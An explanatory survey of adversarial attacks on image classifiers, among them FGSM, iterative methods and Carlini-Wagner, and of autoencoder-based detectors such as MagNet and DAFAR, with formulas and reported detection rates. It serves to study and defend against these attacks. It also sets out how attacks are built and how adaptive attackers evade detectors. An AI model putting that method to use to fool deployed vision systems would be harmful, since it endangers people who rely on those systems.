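# Detecting adversarial images with autoencoders, feature squeezing and memory modules

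## How adversarial images are made and how a detector is scored

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Images are the best-studied case. A person sees the same object in the altered image as before, but a neural network puts it in a different class, often with high confidence. Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to this effect in image classifiers in 2014. It is a practical concern wherever automatic decisions rely on images, as in driving, face recognition or medical imaging.

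Some defences retrain or redesign the classifier so that it resists adversarial images. Others leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that flags suspicious images. Several detectors simplify or rebuild the image and measure what changes. An autoencoder compresses the image to a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's prediction on the image with its prediction on a simplified copy, for example one with fewer colours. A memory module restricts the rebuilding to using stored patterns of normal images. Published detection rates for these methods vary widely, partly because testers choose different attacks, run them at different strengths and count the results differently.

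*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example using two classifiers, the model and a human annotator. The altered image must change the model's label but not the human's, and it must stay within a set distance of the original, measured in the features a human uses. Nobody can compute those features directly, so researchers usually measure the distance between pixel values instead. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a class the attacker chose in advance. Steering models output a number rather than a class, so *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) counts an attack as successful when the predicted angle moves by more than 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1.

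### Why small changes add up

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, uses grey-scale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each of the 784 pixels has a brightness between 0 and 1. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the products, and labels the image "3" if the total is positive and "7" if it is negative. Suppose every weight is either +0.5 or −0.5, and an image of a 3 gets a total of +5.

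The attacker now lowers each pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and raises each pixel with a negative weight by 0.02. Each change lowers the total by 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, so the 784 changes lower it by 7.84, to −2.84, and the classifier outputs "7". Each pixel changes by about five steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Random noise of the same size, which moves each pixel up or down by 0.02 at random, would typically shift the total by only about 0.28 because most of the changes cancel.

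Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put the argument in general form. If $w$ is the list of weights and $\eta$ the list of changes, then

$$w^\top (x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta .$$

With $n$ inputs, an average weight of size $m$ and a change of size $\varepsilon$ to each input, the last term can reach $\varepsilon m n$, so it grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. In their test on MNIST, a logistic regression that separated 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% after a change of 0.25 per pixel. That change is large, but MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them.

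Deep networks are not linear, and how far the argument applies to them is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption on piecewise-linear networks, a common kind that divides the input space into regions and behaves linearly within each. It found that a normal image and its adversarial counterpart lie in different regions, and that the network's output bends more often along the adversarial direction than along a random one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial version and found that the network's raw score for the target class changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, since a path with many slight bends may still be nearly straight. The worked sum shows how small changes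 accumulate, but it doesn't settle why deep networks in particular are vulnerable.

### Three distances

The size of an alteration depends on the ruler. Write $\delta = x' - x$ for the difference between the altered image and the original. Most attacks keep one of three quantities small:

- The L-infinity distance, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any one pixel value. It puts no limit on how many pixels change.
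- The L2 distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is the ordinary straight-line distance. It can stay small when many pixels change a little.
- The L0 distance is the number of pixels that change at all, by whatever amount.

The L-infinity, L2 and L0 distances can rank the same changes to an image differently. In a patch of four pixels, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.1, an L2 distance of 0.2 and an L0 distance of 4. Changing only one pixel, by 0.2, gives an L-infinity distance of 0.2, an L2 distance of 0.2 and an L0 distance of 1. The two changes have the same L2 distance, although the first is faint noise and the second is a visible speck.

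Carlini and Wagner use all three measures and say that none perfectly matches what people perceive. The mismatch is clear in transformation attacks, which filter, rotate, shift or warp an image. A small rotation changes nearly every pixel value but leaves the object recognisable.

### The attacks used as yardsticks

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, applies the trick of the linear example to any network whose gradients the attacker can compute. Let $J(x,y)$ be the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class $y$ a low probability. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and takes one step:

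$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

Every pixel's brightness changes by the same amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, except where that would take it outside the valid range. This adds an even layer of noise over the whole picture. Carlini and Wagner point out that Goodfellow's group designed the method to be fast rather than to find the smallest change that works.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned the single step into many small ones:

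$$x'_0 = x, \qquad x'_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big( x'_N + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x'_N,y)\big)\Big).$$

After each step of size $\alpha$, the clipping function limits each pixel's total change from its original value to $\varepsilon$. One setup moves each pixel by one brightness level per step and chooses the number of steps from $\varepsilon$, with 10 steps for a limit of 8 levels. This version is called the basic iterative method (BIM) or iterated FGSM. Recomputing the gradient after every step allows the attack to correct its direction and produces finer noise. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a similar method that starts from a random point near the image and may restart several times.

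Neither version guarantees that the classifier will make a mistake. Kurakin and colleagues tested one-step FGSM on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large photo collection, and found that it roughly halved the Inception v3 classifier's accuracy even at the smallest $\varepsilon$. Accuracy stayed at about that level until $\varepsilon$ reached 32 out of 255, and above that the noise made the images unrecognizable to people too. Kurakin and colleagues call every generated image "adversarial", even if the classifier labels it correctly, and this usage affects how one counts detections.

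The Carlini-Wagner attack treats the problem as a search for the smallest sufficient change. For a chosen target class $t$ it solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

while keeping every pixel in the valid range. The first term is the size of the change, which the L2 version squares. $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, before the final layer turns scores into probabilities, so $f$ measures how far the target class still trails its strongest rival. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest value of $c$ that still produces the mistake, with 20 rounds of binary search and 10,000 optimisation steps in each round.

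The confidence parameter $\kappa$ sets how far the search tries to push the target class's raw score above that of its strongest rival. Suppose the target has a score of 4 and the rival a score of 7. Then $f$ is 3, and the search reduces it by closing the gap. With $\kappa = 0$, the term stops falling once the scores are level, and the search then works only on shrinking the change to the image. The finished image therefore sits close to the border between the two classes. With $\kappa = 5$, the term keeps falling until the target leads by 5, which gives a more confident mistake and usually a larger change. Tests of detectors should report this setting, since an image near the border may return to its correct class after a slight alteration. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tuned their attacks to produce high-confidence mistakes because their classifiers are so confident on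 normal images that a low-confidence prediction would reveal the attack.

The L-infinity and L0 versions need extra machinery, because ordinary gradient descent handles those distances badly. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives the L-infinity form as

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\, f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(\delta_i - \tau,\, 0),$$

which penalises only changes above a limit $\tau$. The attack starts with $\tau$ at 1 and lowers it until the search finds no further solution. The L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly. After each run it identifies pixels that had little effect, fixes them at their original values, and tries again with those that remain, until the L2 attack fails. What is left is a large change to a handful of pixels.

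Xu and colleagues measured the result of each attack using all three distances. The table gives their averages for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, with 100 starting images per attack. The Carlini-Wagner attacks in the table target the class that follows the correct one in order.

| Attack | Largest change to a pixel value (L-infinity) | L2 distance | Share of pixels changed (L0) | Success rate |
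|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.016 | 0.863 | 99.7% | 85% |
| Iterated FGSM | 0.008 | 0.368 | 99.3% | 92% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 0.012 | 0.446 | 99.0% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.034 | 0.288 | 76.8% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 0.650 | 2.103 | 1.9% | 100% |

The L2 attack makes a third of the total change that FGSM makes, and the L0 attack leaves almost every pixel alone while altering a few drastically. These more precise attacks are slower. FGSM took 0.02 seconds per image, the L2 attack about 10 seconds, and the L0 attack six minutes. An attack's name is also a poor guide to its strength. On MNIST, the same group ran FGSM with changes of 0.302 per pixel, nearly twenty times the CIFAR-10 value, and it fooled the classifier on only 46% of images.

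AdvGAN moves the cost to an earlier stage. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, train a generator network $G$ that takes an image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$ made for that image. A second network, the discriminator $D$, learns at the same time to tell the altered images from real ones, a set-up that machine-learning researchers call a generative adversarial network. The training objective has three parts:

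$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{hinge}},$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x\, \ell\big(x+G(x),\,t\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\big(1-D(x+G(x))\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0,\ \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ means the average over training images. The first term is the classifier's loss for the target class $t$, so reducing it pushes the altered images towards that class. The second term decreases as the generator's images become harder for the discriminator to distinguish from real ones. The third term penalizes only perturbations whose size exceeds a bound $c$, which is not the Carlini-Wagner constant here. Training adjusts $G$ to lower the total and $D$ to raise it.

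The resulting perturbation is a learned pattern that differs for each image. The discriminator term matters for detection because it makes the altered images look more like normal ones, and an autoencoder detector measures how far an image departs from normal. The term also made the attack more successful. On MNIST, with changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, the full objective fooled the classifier in 98.3% of cases, against 91.1% without the term. Once trained, the generator produced 1,000 adversarial images in less than 0.01 seconds, whereas Xiao and colleagues needed more than three hours with an optimisation attack.

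### Autoencoders, detection and purification

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an image $x$ into a short code, for instance 50 numbers in place of 784 pixels, and the decoder turns the code back into an image $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both halves to minimize the average difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ over a collection of normal images. It needs no class labels or adversarial examples. Because the code is much smaller than the image, the network learns to keep what normal images have in common and loses much of the rest.

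The reconstruction error is the distance between an input and its rebuilt version, $\|x-\hat{x}\|$. A detector can use it to measure how unusual an input is, because a network trained on normal images should rebuild them well and adversarial patterns badly.

The smaller the perturbation, the harder it is to detect from reconstruction error. If a perfect autoencoder returns the same $\hat{x}$ for an image and its altered version, then by the triangle inequality the two reconstruction errors differ by at most $\|\delta\|_2$, the L2 size of the change. In the CIFAR-10 figures above, that is about 0.86 for FGSM and 0.29 for the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner. If the reconstruction errors of normal images already vary by more than this, that variation hides the alteration. One solution is to run the classifier on both $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and compare the two predictions, because a change too small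 to notice in the pixels may have a large effect on the classifier's output.

A rebuilt image can be used for detection or purification. In detection, the system computes a score and rejects the input if the score is too high. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this as the classifier refusing to predict a label. Xu and colleagues give the example of an autonomous drone that returns to base when it finds an adversarial input, and note that the operator of an online service could use detections to identify and exclude malicious clients. In purification, the system classifies $\hat{x}$ instead of the suspect image, because rebuilding may have removed the perturbation. The user always gets an answer, but it may be wrong.

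Detection and purification need different measures. The detection rate is the share of adversarial images that the system flags, while purification is scored by the share that the classifier labels correctly after cleaning. Some papers combine the two in a defence success rate, the share of attacks that either stage stops. If a detector flags 60 of 100 adversarial images and purification corrects 30 of the remaining 40, the detection rate is 60% and the defence success rate is 90%.

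### Thresholds and error rates

A detector of this kind gives each image a score, such as the reconstruction error, and flags the image when the score exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples it flags. The false positive rate is the share of normal images it flags.

Suppose that ten normal images have the scores 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.40, and that ten adversarial images have the scores 0.06, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90, 1.20, 1.60 and 1.90. Moving the threshold changes both rates together:

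| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 70% | 10% |
| 0.12 | 90% | 20% |

Every row uses the same detector and the same images, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

The AUC, or area under the curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve, called the ROC curve, plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. In the example, the adversarial image scores higher in 92 of the 100 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.92.

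Xu and colleagues used only normal images to set their detector's threshold, at a level that no more than 5% of them exceeded. They then measured the detection and false positive rates on held-out images. On MNIST, the detector flagged 98.15% of successful adversarial examples at a false positive rate of 3.98%. For a comparison with another defence, they raised the threshold until the false positive rate fell to 0.40%, which lowered the detection rate to 78.75%. The held-out half contained about 500 normal images, so the change reduced false alarms from about 20 to 2. At this stricter setting the detector missed about a fifth of attacks, even though its AUC was 99.44%. The false positive rate on new images can also exceed the 5% target, as it did on ImageNet, where it was 8.33%.

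Detection rates also depend on which images count as adversarial. Xu and colleagues normally leave out failed attempts. An attempt fails if the classifier still labels the altered image correctly or, in a targeted attack, does not assign it to the target class. Their MNIST detector flagged only 20% of failed attempts. At the stricter threshold, the detection rate was 78.75% for successful attacks and 69.08% for all attempts.

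### What the attacker knows

An attacker who can't see inside the classifier or the detector may still be able to submit images, read the outputs, and use them to train a substitute model. The attacker can then attack the substitute, because adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. An attacker who knows only the classifier has its architecture and weights, can compute the gradients that FGSM and Carlini-Wagner require, and prepares images as if no detector existed. An attacker who knows both can search for an image that the classifier gets wrong and that also scores below the detector's threshold. Xu and colleagues call this much harder than finding an adversarial example alone.

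A static attack, which some papers call "oblivious", is made without regard to the detector, while an adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker has the classifier but is unaware of the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained but does not have the trained detector itself. A perfect-knowledge attacker has both the classifier and the detector.

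The older terms "white-box" and "black-box" are ambiguous here because they come from a setting with only one model. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define a white-box attack as one with complete access to the target model, and Deng and colleagues use the term in the same way. Neither definition mentions a detector. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) reserves "white-box" for an attacker who knows both the classifier and the detector. It calls an attacker who is unaware of the detector "black-box", even though that attacker works directly on the unprotected network. The feature squeezing paper uses "white-box" in both senses, once for attackers unaware of the defence and once for an attacker who exploits the internals of a rival defence. AdvGAN is called "semi-whitebox" because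 the attacker needs the classifier to train the generator but not afterwards.

In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) grade an attacker's knowledge of the classifier and of the detector on separate scales. An attack can therefore be white-box towards the classifier and zero-knowledge towards the detector, which is the usual condition in static tests with FGSM and Carlini-Wagner.

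## Autoencoder detectors tested on standard image sets

Autoencoder detectors rely on the assumption that normal images lie on or near a surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and almost any random choice of those numbers looks like static. Normal images are rare among the possibilities, but they are connected, because turning a cat's head slightly or brightening the background a little gives another normal image. An autoencoder trained on normal images learns an approximation of the surface and tends to output images close to it, so the reconstruction error estimates how far an input lies from the surface.

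Reconstruction error measures only the part of a change that moves an image away from the surface near which normal images lie. For example, two-pixel images whose pixels are always equally bright lie on a line. An autoencoder that stores the average of the two pixels and uses it for both reconstructs (0.5, 0.5) perfectly. If an attacker changes that image to (0.6, 0.4), the autoencoder still returns (0.5, 0.5), an error of 0.14. Changing it to (0.6, 0.6) moves it just as far, but along the line, so the error is zero. Detection therefore works only if adversarial changes move images further from the surface than normal images already are.

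### How MagNet works

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) presents a defence based on this assumption. It needs no adversarial examples for training and does not alter the classifier. The paper gives two reasons why a classifier fails on adversarial images. An image far from the surface may belong to no class, but the classifier has to choose one. An image close to the surface may fall where the classifier has generalised badly. MagNet uses detectors to reject the distant images and another autoencoder, the "reformer", to pull the nearby ones back towards the surface.

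MagNet's autoencoder for CIFAR-10 has three small layers, none of which shrinks the image, so it lacks the usual compressed representation. Meng and Chen add noise to its training images so that copying the input is no longer the best solution.

One type of detector measures the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat{x}\|_p$. With $p=1$ it adds up the absolute differences between pixels, and with $p=2$ it gives more weight to large differences. This detector misses adversarial images that rebuild well, so a further type asks the classifier for its class probabilities on the input, $P=f(x)$, and on the rebuilt copy, $Q=f(\hat{x})$. It scores the difference between them with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

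$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

The divergence is zero when the two lists of probabilities agree. With a very confident classifier, it can also be close to zero when the raw class scores differ considerably, so MagNet divides those scores by a "temperature" before turning them into probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, and the top class scores 20 higher than the other on the input and 8 higher on the rebuilt copy. Without a temperature, the top probabilities are almost 100% and 99.97%, and the divergence is about 0.0001. With a temperature of 10, they become 88% and 69%, and the divergence rises to about 0.028.

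Meng and Chen set the thresholds using 5,000 normal validation images. On MNIST, each of MagNet's two reconstruction-error detectors may wrongly reject at most 0.1% of those images, or five. On CIFAR-10, the limit is 0.5% for the one reconstruction-error detector and 1% for each of the two divergence detectors, which use temperatures of 10 and 40. MagNet rejects an image if any detector flags it, so the false positive rate on the CIFAR-10 validation images could reach 2.5%. The reformer rebuilds every image that passes, normal or not, and the classifier labels the rebuilt version.

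### What MagNet's accuracy counts

Meng and Chen count a decision on an adversarial image as correct if a detector rejects the image or the classifier labels the reformed image correctly. The "accuracy" they report is therefore a defence success rate, not a detection rate. A result of 93.7% could mean that the detectors rejected nearly all the adversarial images, or that they rejected few and the classifier labelled most of the others correctly after reforming.

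The table gives their results for attacks that did not take MagNet into account. The DeepFool attack repeatedly estimates where the nearest class border is and steps towards it. The two numbers after FGSM and iterated FGSM are the sizes of the change to the image on MNIST and on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
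| FGSM, 0.005 / 0.025 | 96.8% | 100.0% | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| FGSM, 0.010 / 0.050 | 91.1% | 100.0% | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| Iterated FGSM, L2 limit 0.5 / 0.25 | 86.7% | 99.2% | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| Iterated FGSM, L2 limit 1.0 / 0.50 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepFool | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
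| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |

The perfect FGSM scores on MNIST are weak evidence for MagNet, because a change of 0.005 is little more than one brightness level in 256 and the unprotected classifier still labelled 96.8% of the altered images correctly. The FGSM test on CIFAR-10 is more informative, since the attack fooled the classifier on more than half of the images. But its changes of 0.025 and 0.050 were larger than the 0.016 that Xu and colleagues used on the same data, and larger changes are easier to detect. The Carlini-Wagner results are the best evidence for MagNet because all of those images fooled the unprotected classifier.

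Meng and Chen tested MagNet on CIFAR-10 against the Carlini-Wagner attack, varying the attack's confidence parameter $\kappa$ from 0 to 100. At low confidence the reformer usually restores the right label, and at high confidence the attack changes the image enough for the detectors to catch it. MagNet is weakest at intermediate confidence, where the reformer has begun to fail and the detectors do not yet respond, but it still stopped more than 80% of attacks there. On MNIST it stopped over 99% at every setting from 0 to 40.

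The defence also lowers accuracy on normal images, from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. In a test set of 10,000 normal CIFAR-10 images, the system would mislabel or reject about 380 more, which raises the error rate by two fifths, from 9.4% to 13.2%, although Meng and Chen call this loss small.

Attackers who know MagNet's parameters can defeat it. Meng and Chen also say they cannot rule out that their good results reflect weak attacks.

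### Why the smallest perturbations slip through

On CIFAR-10, MagNet did worse against the iterated L2 attack when the change to the image was smaller (76.3%) than when it was larger (83.3%), even though the smaller change fooled the undefended classifier less often. The geometry of reconstruction error may explain this difference.

Even if the autoencoder removes a perturbation $\delta$ completely, the reconstruction error rises by at most $\|\delta\|_2$, and usually by much less. With $r=x-\hat{x}$ for the normal image, the new error is

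$$\|r+\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\|r\|_2^2+2\,r^\top\delta+\|\delta\|_2^2}.$$

The middle term depends on whether the perturbation points in the same direction as the autoencoder's reconstruction error. An attack on the classifier isn't designed to match that direction, and two unrelated directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the middle term is close to zero.

Suppose a normal image has a reconstruction error of 3, or about 14 brightness levels for a typical pixel value. A Carlini-Wagner perturbation with an L2 size of 0.29, the average that Xu and colleagues measured, raises the error to $\sqrt{9+0.084}$, or 3.01. An FGSM change of 0.050 per pixel value has an L2 size of about 2.8 and raises the error to 4.1. If normal images have errors from 2 to 5, no threshold can detect the increase of 0.01.

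An autoencoder that fails to remove the perturbation is no better at detecting it. If it copies $\delta$ into its output, the altered image $x+\delta$ is reconstructed as $\hat{x}+\delta$, and the difference between them is exactly $r$, the same as for the unaltered image. A more capable autoencoder has smaller errors on normal images, which should make small perturbations easier to detect, but it may also copy those perturbations more faithfully.

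In *Self-Supervised Adversarial Example Detection by Disentangled Representation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make the same diagnosis and call it the "too strong generalization ability" of autoencoders. They built their own version of MagNet's pixel autoencoder and tested it on CIFAR-10. Its AUC was 0.502 against the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner and 0.505 against DeepFool, about what random guessing would give. Against FGSM with changes of 0.05, its AUC was 0.662.

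The AUC of 0.502 is compatible with MagNet's 93.7% against the same kind of attack, because Zhang and colleagues tested only the reconstruction error. MagNet also has divergence detectors and a reformer, added for cases where reconstruction error fails. The copy also compresses each CIFAR-10 image into 128 numbers, while MagNet's autoencoder keeps the full size. On MNIST, where the copy uses only four numbers, its AUC against FGSM was 0.07, so the autoencoder nearly always reconstructed altered digits better than normal ones, the reverse of what the method assumes. Zhang and colleagues say that their versions perform slightly better than the originals, but this result makes the copy a doubtful guide to MagNet on MNIST.

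### Rebuilding from the classifier's own features

A tiny perturbation of the pixels must become large somewhere inside the classifier to change its prediction. *DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) uses this by making the classifier's feature-extracting layers the encoder and training a decoder to rebuild the image from their features. If an attack has disturbed the features enough to change the label, the decoder should produce a visibly wrong image.

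In a test on 1,000 MNIST digits, FGSM with changes of 0.3 per pixel moved the features by an average L2 distance of 103, and PGD of the same strength moved them by 96. Random noise of comparable size moved them by 63, so the attacks moved the features only about one and a half times as far as noise did.

DAFAR adds another step because the size of the error alone did not separate weak attacks from normal images. It subtracts the rebuilt image from the input and passes this "error image" to a second autoencoder, trained only on error images from normal inputs. If the second autoencoder rebuilds the error image badly, DAFAR flags the input. This catches errors with an unusual pattern as well as large ones.

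Liu and colleagues set the threshold at the upper end of the range that covers 99.7% of normal scores on MNIST (about three standard deviations above the mean) and 95% on CIFAR-10 (about two). The measured false positive rates were 0.16% on MNIST and 3.49% on CIFAR-10. Their printed formula also divides the standard deviation by the number of training images, which is probably a misprint, because it would put the threshold almost at the mean and flag about half of all normal images.

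DAFAR detected every FGSM image on MNIST at all the strengths tested. On CIFAR-10 it detected 100% at most strengths, but fewer when the attack was very weak. Liu and colleagues plot the results for Carlini-Wagner, PGD and another attack as curves, and conclude that DAFAR handles different attack methods about as well as MagNet and feature squeezing do. Its numerical advantage therefore comes from the results on FGSM, the easiest of these attacks for a reconstruction-based detector. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that DAFAR is less effective at very low attack strengths, and suggest adding an image filter to clean the adversarial images it misses.

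In DAFAR, Liu and colleagues train the classifier and the decoder together, with a loss that adds the reconstruction error to the classification error. They say that the method does not modify the target network, but an operator with a finished classifier would have to retrain it. Their CIFAR-10 classifier reached 86.17% accuracy, while Meng and Chen's, with nearly the same convolutional layers, reached 90.6%. Other differences in training may explain the gap, but the claim that joint training does not reduce accuracy needs a direct comparison.

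Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, leave a trained classifier unchanged and train a separate autoencoder on the output of each of several hidden layers. They argue that most layers stretch small differences and that the effect multiplies across layers. Ten layers that each stretched a difference by a factor of 1.5 would together stretch it by a factor of about 58. A final detector combines the reconstruction error and the size of the code from each autoencoder.

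In their measurements, FGSM images leave the region of normal data after the first block of layers, while DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and PGD images leave it only near the end of the network. The table gives the AUC on CIFAR-10 for two kinds of classifier, with the final detector trained either on normal images alone or on both normal and adversarial images.

| Classifier | Training of the final detector | FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner L2 | PGD |
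|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Normal images only | 0.784 | 0.653 | 0.682 | 0.942 |
| DenseNet | Adversarial examples too | 1.000 | 0.914 | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| ResNet | Normal images only | 0.972 | 0.782 | 0.743 | 0.773 |
| ResNet | Adversarial examples too | 1.000 | 0.864 | 0.950 | 0.974 |

The detector trained on adversarial examples used the complete codes, but Wójcik and colleagues found that it did nearly as well with just the reconstruction errors and code sizes. The hidden layers therefore contain enough information to detect most Carlini-Wagner images. A detector trained only on normal images uses this information poorly, because its training data doesn't show which unusual values indicate an attack. Its AUC of about 0.7 is better than chance but too low for practical use.

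### Training on mismatched images

Zhang and colleagues tried to give an autoencoder the benefits of training on adversarial examples without using any. An adversarial picture of a cat still looks like a cat, but the classifier scores it as a dog. The researchers imitated this mismatch by combining features from two normal images.

Their design splits, or "disentangles", each image into two parts. An encoder extracts a semantic feature $s$ that describes what the image looks like, and the classifier's raw scores supply a class feature $c$. A decoder $D$ rebuilds the image from both. When $s_i$ and $c_i$ come from the same normal image, training makes the output $x'_i=D(s_i,c_i)$ resemble that image. When the class feature comes from a different image $j$, training applies the penalty

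$$\max\big(0,\ d-\|D(s_i,c_j)-x'_i\|_2\big),$$

which disappears only when the mismatched output lies at least a distance $d$ from the matched one. The decoder thus learns to rebuild an image badly when its appearance and its class scores disagree. A discriminator network, like the one in AdvGAN, pushes all the outputs to look realistic. The method also exaggerates the differences between class scores when the classifier is unsure, since an adversarial image with a hesitant label would otherwise produce too weak a mismatch.

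Zhang and colleagues describe 30 attack settings, of which 24 are static and six adaptive. The static settings cover eight attacks on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey-scale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. These are some of the AUC values on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Pixel autoencoder | Rebuilding from class scores alone | Disentangled autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 0.05 | 0.662 | 0.821 | 0.998 |
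| PGD, L-infinity 0.01 | 0.470 | 0.886 | 0.999 |
| DeepFool | 0.505 | 0.817 | 0.995 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.502 | 0.830 | 0.998 |

The middle column shows how well detection works when the image is rebuilt from class scores alone. Zhang and colleagues present this as a version of Wójcik's method, although Wójcik's group rebuilt the outputs of hidden layers rather than the image. The disentangled autoencoder did less well on the simpler data sets, with AUCs from 0.937 to 0.998 on MNIST and from 0.888 to 0.991 on Fashion-MNIST. Rebuilding from class scores alone did better than the disentangled autoencoder on several MNIST attacks, including Carlini-Wagner, where the AUCs were 0.987 and 0.975 respectively.

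The detector's AUC of 0.999 against a weak PGD attack on CIFAR-10 is hard to explain. The attack, with an L2 limit of 0.1, lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 86.9% to 74.4%, so most of the altered images kept their correct labels. The appearance of those images still matches their class scores, so the decoder should rebuild them well. Zhang and colleagues say they passed all the test images to the detector. If the AUC includes the failed attacks, the detector must be picking up something other than the mismatch it was designed to find.

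### Matching predictions instead of pixels

Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, argue that pixel error is the wrong training goal. The attacker wants a minimal change in the pixels and a maximal change in the classifier's output. An autoencoder that reproduces pixels faithfully returns an image close to the altered input, where the same perturbation may still work. They train the autoencoder $A$ to preserve the classifier's output:

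$$\min_A\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M(A(x))\big).$$

$M(x)$ is the classifier's list of class probabilities, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one list differs from another. Training uses only normal images and keeps the classifier fixed. The formula doesn't require the rebuilt image $A(x)$ to look like $x$, so the rebuilt images look like noise to a person, although the classifier assigns them to the right class. The same divergence is the detection score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system flags the image and takes the label from the rebuilt version.

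MagNet's divergence detector also compares predictions, but only when testing an image; its autoencoder is trained on pixel error. Vacanti and Van Looveren trained the same autoencoder with each goal to measure the effect of the change. The table gives the classifier's accuracy before and after an L2 Carlini-Wagner attack.

| Data and classifier | No attack | Attack, no defence | Trained on pixels | Trained on predictions |
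|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 0.6% | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.6% | 10.5% | 91.7% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, simple network | 80.2% | 0.0% | 60.2% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 93.2% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 80.5% |

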